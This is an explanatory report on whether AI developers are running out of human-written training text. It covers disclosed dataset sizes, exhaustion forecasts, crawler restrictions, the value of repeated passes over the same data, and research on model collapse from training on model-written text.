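The 2022 forecast put the whole stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words and gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for when a dataset would reach that size. Those dates closely matched the April 2024 announcement of Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. In April 2025, Alibaba announced that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which exceeded even the high estimate of the stock, 17 trillion words or about 21 trillion tokens.

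Training continued anyway because developers had turned to well-cleaned web pages, which the forecasters had listed as one way their date could prove irrelevant. Their estimate of the demand for text was about right, but their estimate of the supply was much too low.

Llama 3 shows that a dataset had grown larger than the estimated stock, but not that Meta had used the particular books, papers and programs that the forecasters counted. Meta's reports don't settle whether it had. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of what developers publish about pre-training, found that the report on the first Llama model lists its sources by name with the share taken from each, while the later Llama reports give only broad categories.

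### The datasets of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 forecast was that the largest datasets would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Growth at that rate from the size of Llama 3's dataset would bring the largest to about 150 trillion tokens by the end of 2026.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish a token count. Moonshot AI did so in *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), and Meituan in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and on the page for *LongCat-2.0*. Other counts come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and two Korean reports, *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's count in the table comes from Kili Technology, a data company, and the count for Trinity Large, an American open-weight model, comes from a tracker kept by Tramel. The last column shows how large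 the largest dataset would have been by that month if it had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Projected largest dataset (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 27 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 45 |
| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | more than 20 | 52 |
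| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 17 | 69 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | about 15, on top of Kimi K2's | 75 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 33.6 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 100 |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | more than 35 | 100 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 116 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 | 116 |

Qwen3's token count was exactly on the projected line. Since then the highest disclosed counts have hardly moved, while the projection has more than tripled. (Meta reported a slightly higher count for Llama 4 Scout in the same month as Qwen3, about 40 trillion, but it included images and video.) From Llama 3 to LongCat-2.0, the count grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate a dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2032, at the end of the forecast's 80% interval.

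It would be easy to read this plateau as a sign that the text is running short. But the companies in the table may simply have lacked the chips to use more. Most of their models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token, so its pre-training took about

$$6 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \times 33 \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

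This is less than half of what GPT-4 took in 2023. DeepSeek heavily overtrained, using about 670 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI puts the best ratio for its kind of model at roughly 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but it also overtrains, typically using 500 to 1,000 for its main models. A company that already overtrains this much has little reason to look for another 100 trillion tokens until it can afford a bigger model.

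### What the leading laboratories use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many tokens they train their leading models on, and their datasets could be much larger than any in the table. Because the 2024 forecast is about the largest training runs, nobody outside these companies can properly check it.

Compute gives a rough range for how much text a model was trained on. The largest run in a summary of findings by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of text for that budget is about 41 trillion tokens. If xAI had instead used as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek, it would have needed about 240 trillion, more than half of the effective stock. Part of Grok 4's compute probably went to reinforcement learning, which would lower both figures. The range is too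 wide to tell whether a company has plenty of text left or is close to the limit.

Projecting from compute gives a different date than projecting from token counts. The forecasters calculated that a compute-optimal run would use the whole effective stock of text at $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so at that rate a run that size would come in mid-2028, the forecast's central date. Disclosed datasets have fallen well behind the projection, but compute has not. Which is the better guide depends on how much of the new compute goes into pretraining on text.

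### What a token count leaves out

These numbers are less comparable than they look, because models cut text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* describes a custom tokenizer, the program that does this cutting, which can merge several words into one token. The paper calculates that the text it counts as 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared.

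Repetition is another difficulty, because developers usually report how many tokens the model read, including any repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* explains that Epoch AI's database instead counts each piece of data once, however many times a model sees it. The effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens already allows for repeats, so it can be compared directly with the developers' totals, but the amount of distinct text in use may be well below the figures in the table.

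Not all of the training text is written by humans, either. According to VentureBeat, Trinity Large's makers used over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data (text that models had written or rewritten), nearly half of the total. *A.X K2 Technical Report* also lists synthetic data among the training sources, but its description of the mixture doesn't give the amount.

The audit by Islam and Zaman shows how little the public can learn about this. They checked 27 releases of open-weight models, but no closed models, against criteria from an established transparency index. Twenty-three releases disclosed the size of the training data, but only five met the criterion for disclosing how the developers had acquired it, and none met the criterion for disclosing which subjects it covered. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its earliest models in the audit to 3 for the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4.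 DeepSeek says only that pre-training uses publicly available information from the internet and data licensed from third parties.

Microsoft's report is the most useful one here. The company used no synthetic data in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written text from its corpus, which it assembled from web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and specialised material. It processed every source itself and used no open training datasets. It trained on 30 trillion tokens of this text before a later stage of 3.55 trillion. Some of the text was licensed, and some may have been repeated. Still, 30 trillion tokens is about twice as much as Meta used for Llama 3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that usable human text had run out by 2024 or 2025.

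### The case that data has peaked

Several well-known people in AI have said that public human text has run out. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as we know it "will unquestionably end". He said that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet", as reported in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and added that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*.

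Sutskever's argument doesn't depend on the comparison with fossil fuel, which is a little misleading because training on a page doesn't use it up. If compute grows several times over every year and the stock of text barely grows, a method that needs both to grow together must eventually stop working. Epoch AI's forecasters had said the same six months earlier, but they expected the limit in 2028, while Sutskever spoke as if it had already arrived. He gave no figure for how much text existed or how much of it developers had used. He may have meant only the text worth adding to the datasets he knew, which is a smaller amount than the forecasters counted.

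Elon Musk went further in January 2025. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* gives his claim as "all human data for AI training has been exhausted". Taken literally, this is false. Three months later, Qwen3 appeared with a dataset more than twice the size of Llama 3's, and no company had trained on most of the world's private writing. The weaker claim that the best-known public sources were already in every large dataset is quite plausible.

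The most developed argument comes from Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026). Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, argues that AI is moving from being limited by compute, when developers had more text than they had the compute to train on, to being limited by data. He describes the internet as a one-time subsidy, built up over decades for other reasons, that happened to make an excellent training set. As evidence, he points out that models are weakest on subjects the web covers badly. He thinks they would be about as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields.

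Depue puts the stock of useful public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and says developers will soon reach that limit. He doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the central estimate in the 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues. If he took it from there, it isn't independent support. The estimate also includes repeated use of the same text, for which Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the stock by 3 to 5. The distinct text that passes their quality filter is closer to 100 trillion tokens, about three times the size of the largest disclosed datasets.

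His broader argument doesn't depend on the exact count. Reading the web more efficiently can't recover knowledge that nobody has published, such as how a particular company handles an unusual insurance claim or what an experienced machinist does by feel. Depue calls this knowledge the dark matter of the internet, and concludes that how fast AI automates the economy will depend on how fast people collect such data.

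### The case that most data is still unused

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data without exposing it, is more optimistic. It agrees that developers have already used the easily accessible part of the web, but argues that this was only a small part of the world's data. It estimates that people have used less than 0.01% of all data to train, evaluate and run AI, and that the rest comes to more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) and doubles every two years.

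The 180-zettabyte figure is a poor guide to how much text exists, because most of those bytes are probably video, machine logs and copies. One film can take up as much space as thousands of books. Thirty-five trillion tokens take up about 140 terabytes, which is less than a billionth of 180 zettabytes. Even a model trained on every public page ever written would have used only a tiny fraction of the world's data.

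OpenMined's specific examples are more convincing. Health records, laboratory results and companies' internal documents contain information that models need and the web mostly lacks. Conversations with chatbots are another large source. ChatGPT's users were sending around 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025. If the average prompt had 50 tokens, that would be about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any dataset in the table. Many of these prompts will be repetitive or too private to use, and some customers forbid training on theirs. But a company that runs a popular chatbot still has a supply of new human writing that its competitors can't crawl.

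The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Depue also thinks that only a fraction of the useful data is public, and OpenMined accepts that companies have turned from ever larger models to products partly because they lack large new sources of web text. Neither shows that private data can replace public text in the quantities that pre-training uses. Private data is scattered among millions of owners, and developers have to negotiate for it, whereas they could crawl the web without asking permission.

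### Text that exists but is closed to crawlers

Website owners are restricting access to public text. They can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site they may visit. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined about 14,000 web domains that supply popular datasets. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to completely close off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used cleaned sample of the web. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service that restrict crawling covered 45% of C4.

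Websites have continued to close themselves off to AI crawlers since then. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites. It said that more than a million customers had already chosen to block the crawlers.

One reason is lost advertising revenue. A search engine sends readers to the sites it crawls, but a chatbot that answers the question itself may not. OpenMined adds that some AI crawlers return every few hours, and that the volume of crawling has knocked some sites offline. It reports that publishers have responded by blocking crawlers or trying to damage the models that use their work. Many of these blocks also keep out archives and researchers.

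As a result, the stock of text that a developer may use can shrink while the web keeps growing. Suppose the web grows by 5% in a year, from 510 trillion tokens to about 536 trillion, and owners withdraw permission for 10% of the new total. The text that developers may use then falls to about 482 trillion tokens, though people can still read the withdrawn text online.

Restrictions on crawling most affect developers who comply with them, newcomers and anyone who wants recent text. A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and courts in different countries may disagree about whether ignoring it is illegal. A company that copied the web in 2022 also still has its copy.

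The effect on the total supply is smaller than the percentages suggest. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, losing 5% of the stock means text runs out about three weeks sooner, and losing 45% means about eight months sooner. But that calculation treats every token alike. The sites that restrict access first are often those that pay people to write and check their pages, so models could become worse informed about recent events long before developers run short of text in general.

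### The shortage of Chinese text

A developer can also run short of text in one language while having plenty in another. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. These figures come from W3Techs, which surveys websites, so they may not match the shares of text exactly.

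If they did, the Chinese part of the indexed web would hold about 6.6 trillion tokens. The simple version of the 2024 forecast keeps a fifth of the text and uses it four times, which would give an effective stock of about 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Llama 3 was trained on. A model trained only on public Chinese web pages would have run out of text years ago.

Much more Chinese writing exists than this, but a large part of it is inside apps. According to Stan, platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, who have to train on lower-quality sources, and publishers have begun to ban AI training. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance.

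The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building large datasets. They trained seven of the twelve models in the table, including the two with the highest token counts, and they can also use English text. What a model learns about mathematics or programming in English is largely useful in Chinese too. The shortage probably matters more for knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as local law, regional history and the everyday practice of Chinese firms.

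### What developers now buy

Developers increasingly pay for data they can't collect for free. Microsoft and DeepSeek report using licensed data, and Anthropic has bought and scanned printed books. Companies such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write examples, set difficult tasks and grade models' answers.

Depue estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year for data, excluding internal projects. He gives no source or breakdown, though he mentions a rumour that Mercor alone has revenue of $2 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the total. The estimate seems to be at least the right order of magnitude. Reuters reported in July 2025 that two of Mercor's competitors, Surge AI and Scale AI, had together taken in nearly $2 billion during 2024. A market of $7 billion two years later would require fast growth, but no faster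 than that of other AI spending. Depue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 is much more speculative. It requires a fourteenfold increase, but he argues only that an increase of more than tenfold is "quite reasonable".

Even large sums buy little text by the standards of pre-training. At 10 cents a word, a modest rate for an expert, $7 billion would pay for 70 billion words, or about 88 billion tokens. That is 0.6% of Llama 3's dataset. Scanning a million books of 100,000 words each would add about 125 billion tokens, still less than 1%. Developers who spend this money are therefore supplementing the web with material it lacks. Much of that material is for the later stages of training, where a few thousand good tasks can be more useful than billions of ordinary pages.

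In a reply to Depue's essay, one reader argued that companies with rare data will demand contracts that bar the AI developer from keeping any of it, because handing it over would give away their advantage. The same reader wrote that many of the publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they think their archives are worth much more.

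## How much more can be learned from the same text?

Experts can add only a little text by the standards of pre-training, so developers also try to make models learn more from the text they already have. The simplest way is to train on it more than once. As of early 2023, developers had trained most large language models on their text only once. Some evidence supported this practice, as an earlier experiment had found that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

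### Four passes and the decay formula

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues repeated whole datasets instead of small parts of them. They trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens of web text from C4. In one set of runs, they kept model size, compute and the total number of tokens fixed and varied only how many of the tokens were distinct.

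Two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained for 178 billion tokens. One was trained on only new text, while the other made four passes over the same 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. Smaller models did about equally well on 19 language tasks whether they were trained on new text or made four passes over a quarter as much. Many more passes did harm, and in a run of 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through training.

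The researchers then fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. If a model reads $U$ distinct tokens once and then repeats them $R$ times, the training is worth as much as a single pass over

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

new tokens. The constant $R^{*}$ is 15.39. Four passes over 100 billion tokens means three repeats, which gives

$$100 + 100 \times 15.39 \times \left(1 - e^{-3/15.39}\right) \approx 373 \text{ billion tokens}$$

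A model that makes four passes over 100 billion tokens of text reads 400 billion tokens and gets 93% of the value of the same amount of new text. With 40 passes, $R$, the number of repeats after the first pass, is 39. The same formula then gives a value of about 1,517 billion new tokens, only 38% of the 4,000 billion that the model reads. The fortieth pass alone is worth about 8 billion new tokens, and the total can't exceed 1,639 billion however many passes the model makes.

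The result for 40 passes is probably too optimistic. The formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful, and the researchers fitted it without the runs that had clearly got worse. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of each size on different amounts of new text, then looked up how much new text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. This let them avoid relying on a fitted law.

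They found that a second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text, but the value fell quickly after that. With up to about 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a new one after four or five passes. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes. At half value, five passes over 100 billion tokens are worth 300 billion new ones, while the formula gives about 450 billion. Models trained on 300 tokens per parameter reached the halfway point later, at about ten passes.

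The kind of text and the order of the repeats also matter. Twelve passes over ordinary web pages still gave a better model than one pass, but twelve passes over computer code gave a worse one. Chai and Xiong also found that repeating each portion of the data several times in a row led to a much higher loss than going through all the data before repeating any of it, even though each token was used equally often.

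### The best model from a fixed amount of text

These experiments used fairly ordinary training methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They started with only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, their models soon overfitted, meaning that they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text. Even with the best number of passes through the text for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

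Their first remedy was stronger regularisation, which means restraining a model so that it memorises less. They used weight decay, a common method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so the model retains patterns found in many texts better than quirks found on a single page. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. At that setting, performance kept improving as models got larger.

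The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are averaged. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single model tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, while the members of an ensemble learn different ones. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

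| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text saved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | (baseline) |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited members | 3.27 | not stated |
| Large models in an ensemble, both unlimited | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last column shows how many times as much text standard training would need to reach the same loss. All rows but the first are projections to infinite compute. The savings were smaller for models that were actually trained: 2.09 times for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five.

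An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation can avoid most of the extra computation by training a new model (the "student") on text written by an existing model or ensemble (the "teacher"), here mixed with the original data. A student with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models its own size. A student even improved on a single teacher of the same size. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the gain from a single teacher disappears when developers also use ensembles, but the gains from rewriting the original text remain.

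Kim and colleagues also reported a saving of 17.5 times on mathematical text. They gave an existing model extra training on 4 billion tokens, and an ensemble of eight such models slightly outscored a model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. But the comparison flatters the new methods, because the model trained on the full collection used the original settings. Smaller batches alone had accounted for almost 40% of the ensemble's improvement over the original settings on 4 billion tokens. (A batch is the group of texts a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next.)

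The researchers repeated their main tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of similar size. They expect the savings to persist with more text, but Llama 3's dataset was more than 9,000 times the size of their largest.

### Repeat the text or enlarge the model?

A developer with spare compute and no new text can make more passes or train a bigger model. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended doing both, with somewhat more emphasis on passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted every repeated token as if it were new, and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the law is

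$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The last term, the penalty for repetition, grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its distinct text. With ordinary weight decay, $P$ is about 0.023. If a model has one parameter per distinct token and makes five passes (four repeats), the penalty is about 0.09. With 20 distinct tokens per parameter and the same number of passes, it is about 0.005. A more detailed version of the law, in which each extra pass does more damage than the one before, fits the results better.

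According to that version, more passes help only up to a point, beyond which a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and make fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using three laws to choose models for 500 million distinct tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and then training each one. The table gives the results as perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
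|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Lovelace and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic constants of their law from the Chinchilla team's runs, and these fitted their own single-pass runs poorly. The part of the law that reduces the value of extra parameters was mostly compensating for that error. When Lovelace's team refitted the constants to the 2023 runs, the old law also recommended larger models and fewer passes.

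Strong weight decay weakens the case for stopping early. At ten times the usual setting, $P$ fell by roughly 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Models trained on their text only once did worse with strong weight decay at every level of compute. But with 250 million distinct tokens and $10^{19}$ FLOP, strong weight decay lowered the best perplexity from 23.1, reached with 3 billion parameters and two passes, to 20.3, reached with 1 billion parameters and six passes.

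*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for achieving gains beyond those from weight decay. The model predicts each text twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised details. Predicting each text twice roughly doubles the computation for each batch. When added to strong weight decay, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times the distinct text. The largest model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but this is weak evidence of greater ability because guessing would score 50%.

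Xu and colleagues also proposed a scaling law, which answers a different question from Lovelace and colleagues' law. The latter predicts the loss for a given number of passes at a fixed weight decay. The former predicts the best loss after a developer has tuned the passes, the weight decay and the learning rate for each case, so the number of passes does not appear in it:

$$L = E + S^{\alpha/\rho}, \quad \text{where } S = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

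In this law, a larger model never does worse than a smaller one, but it gains more from extra text. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent this because it has separate terms for size and data. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used them to predict the loss at 400 million. Their own law had a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's and 0.033 for the 2023 repetition law. They did not compare it with Lovelace and colleagues' law. The two laws are compatible if careful tuning removes most of the overfitting penalty.

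The number of useful passes over the same text depends heavily on the training method. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion distinct tokens. With conventional large batches, the best result came after 8 passes. Smaller batches raised the best number to 20, probably because noisier adjustments make memorising harder. Min then joined the documents into new sequences for every pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary, which raised the number to 32. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, found that about four passes were best for models of similar size with the same amount of text.

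### Choosing better text

A model also learns more from some pages than from others. Some newer filters score pages with a small model trained to predict which ones will improve a language model's results, and keep the highest-scoring pages. Some older filters relied on simple signs such as Reddit upvotes.

Developers can partly make up for the text lost to a stricter filter by making more passes over what remains. Suppose a developer keeps the best 5% of the web instead of the best 20%, and makes 16 passes instead of four. By the 2023 formula, the smaller collection is worth 71% as much as the larger one, despite being a quarter of the size, even before allowing for its better quality. Min cites research in which several passes over filtered text, with suitable weight decay, gave better results than training on the collection it came from, which was ten times as large.

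Estimates of the total gain from better data are large but rough. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times, though these include gains from text written by models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in AI software may come from better data, which forecasters had usually counted as better algorithms.

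An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the effect of newer training recipes from that of newer datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, two researchers chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations at one level of compute and some at other levels, and scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. They then calculated how much a newer recipe or dataset reduced the compute needed to reach the same score.

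At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap. If they multiplied, using both would cut compute by a factor of about 44, but the measured reduction, a factor of 1.57 a year, compounds to only about 15 over the six years.

The researchers warned that the comparison probably undervalues recipes. Many advances in model design allowed training on huge numbers of chips without failures, a benefit that does not appear in small models. Better data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. The questions were mostly multiple-choice and in English, which favours some datasets. The Pile scored worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because much of The Pile is scientific papers, code and legal documents. The newer datasets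 were mostly different selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so this source of progress is also limited.

### What this does to the exhaustion date

The 2024 forecast had already multiplied the stock of text by 3 to 5 to allow for repetition, and the newer measurements support that range. At the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, five passes over the training text are worth three times the original text, and ten passes for a heavily overtrained model are worth about 5.5 times.

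Better methods could make the stock of text last longer, but the extra time would be limited because demand grows so fast. The table is based on the assumptions that datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as in the 2024 forecast, and that each gain carries over to the largest models.

| Change | Gain in useful text | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3 times | 3–4 months |
| Strong weight decay and very large models | 2.29 times | 11 months |
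| 16 passes instead of four, by the 2023 formula | 2.8 times | 14 months |
| Unlimited passes, by the 2023 formula | 4.4 times | 20 months |
| Very large models in an ensemble | 5.17 times | 22–23 months |

These delays cannot be added up, because several of the methods work by reducing the same overfitting. The 12-fold gain from better datasets doesn't belong in the table, because it is a saving in compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model that needs a twelfth of the compute needs about 3.5 times less text. But a stricter filter also removes text from the stock, and developers would probably spend the saved compute on a better model. So the exhaustion date might hardly move, but the models trained by then would be considerably better.

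Nobody has publicly shown these gains at the size of the leading models. The largest runs by Muennighoff and colleagues used about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. The later work on regularisation and ensembles used far less compute than those runs, mostly with models of up to about 2 billion parameters.

Some of the methods would be hard to scale up even if they kept working. Kim and colleagues' best single model had seven parameters for every distinct token and made eight passes over the data. Using the same ratio and number of passes with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would require a model with 105 trillion parameters and about 150 times Grok 4's compute.

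Modest repetition may harm leading models less than the small ones in these experiments, because leading models have so much more text per parameter. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens had been four passes over 8.25 trillion. With the 49 billion parameters the model uses for each token, Lovelace and colleagues' simplest law gives a negligible penalty of about 0.0004. With all 1.6 trillion parameters, the penalty is about 0.013. Nobody knows which count to use, since the law comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Min says that using a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, is a change especially likely to affect the conclusions.

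Training time could also become the limit. Min extrapolated the trend from the small experiments to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, and got 214 passes in small batches. This would take only about twice Grok 4's compute, but each parameter update has to wait for the one before, so training would last 22.6 years on about 6,000 chips. Min offers the figure as an illustration, since it lies far beyond anything the experiments tested. Larger batches could make training much faster, but would lose some of the benefit of the extra passes.

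## Can text written by models replace human text?

A developer can have a model write new text and train on that, instead of training on the same page several times. If this worked without limit, the stock of human text would hardly matter. The best-known warning against training on model-written text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues), which Nature published in July 2024, a little over a year after the preprint.

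"The Curse of Recursion" (2023) described model collapse, in which models are trained on the output of earlier models and their own output gradually becomes less like the original human text. The models first lose information about what was rare in that text, and in the late stage their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original.

The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which the researchers fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the collection, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. The researchers trained the next model on this artificial collection and repeated the process for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34, and later models were 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list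 of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation.

### Why rare things disappear first

The main cause is chance, and it would operate even if every model learned its training text perfectly. Suppose a collection of a million sentences mentions a certain rare bird once. A perfect model gives that sentence a probability of one in a million. If the model then writes a million sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the bird is

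$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

A model trained only on the new sentences can't learn about a bird that none of them mentions, so once the bird disappears it never returns. If the bird appears twice, the next generation starts from two mentions, but the bird can still disappear later. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that a fact has vanished after a given number of generations.

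| Mentions in the human text | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

A fact mentioned ten times as often lasts about ten times as long. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives a similar rule for simple models of this kind, in which the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

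Real models also add their own errors, as they may give some probability to things that never happen or too little to things that do. The method used to generate text matters too. OPT-125m wrote its continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording, so it probably lost variety faster than it would have with random sampling.

Total collapse, in which only one output remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculated that in the simple sampling model the expected number of generations before this happens grows with the size of the dataset. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. However, a fact mentioned only once can still disappear in the first generation.

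Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

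### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

In the main Wikipedia experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when new text is added to the old instead.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of the same size for training the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

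The growing dataset also gave later models more training text, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore ran a third version, in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original text had also helped.

A simpler kind of model, linear regression, shows why. If each generation replaces the last, the expected error after $n$ generations is proportional to $n$. If the data accumulate, it is proportional to

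$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

When data accumulates, the $i$-th batch makes up a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its mistakes move the model $1/i$ as far and the squared error they add shrinks by $1/i^2$. The total error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its starting value. After ten generations, the error is 1.55 times its starting value with accumulation, about 2.9 times with a growing but purely synthetic dataset, and 10 times if each batch replaces the previous data.

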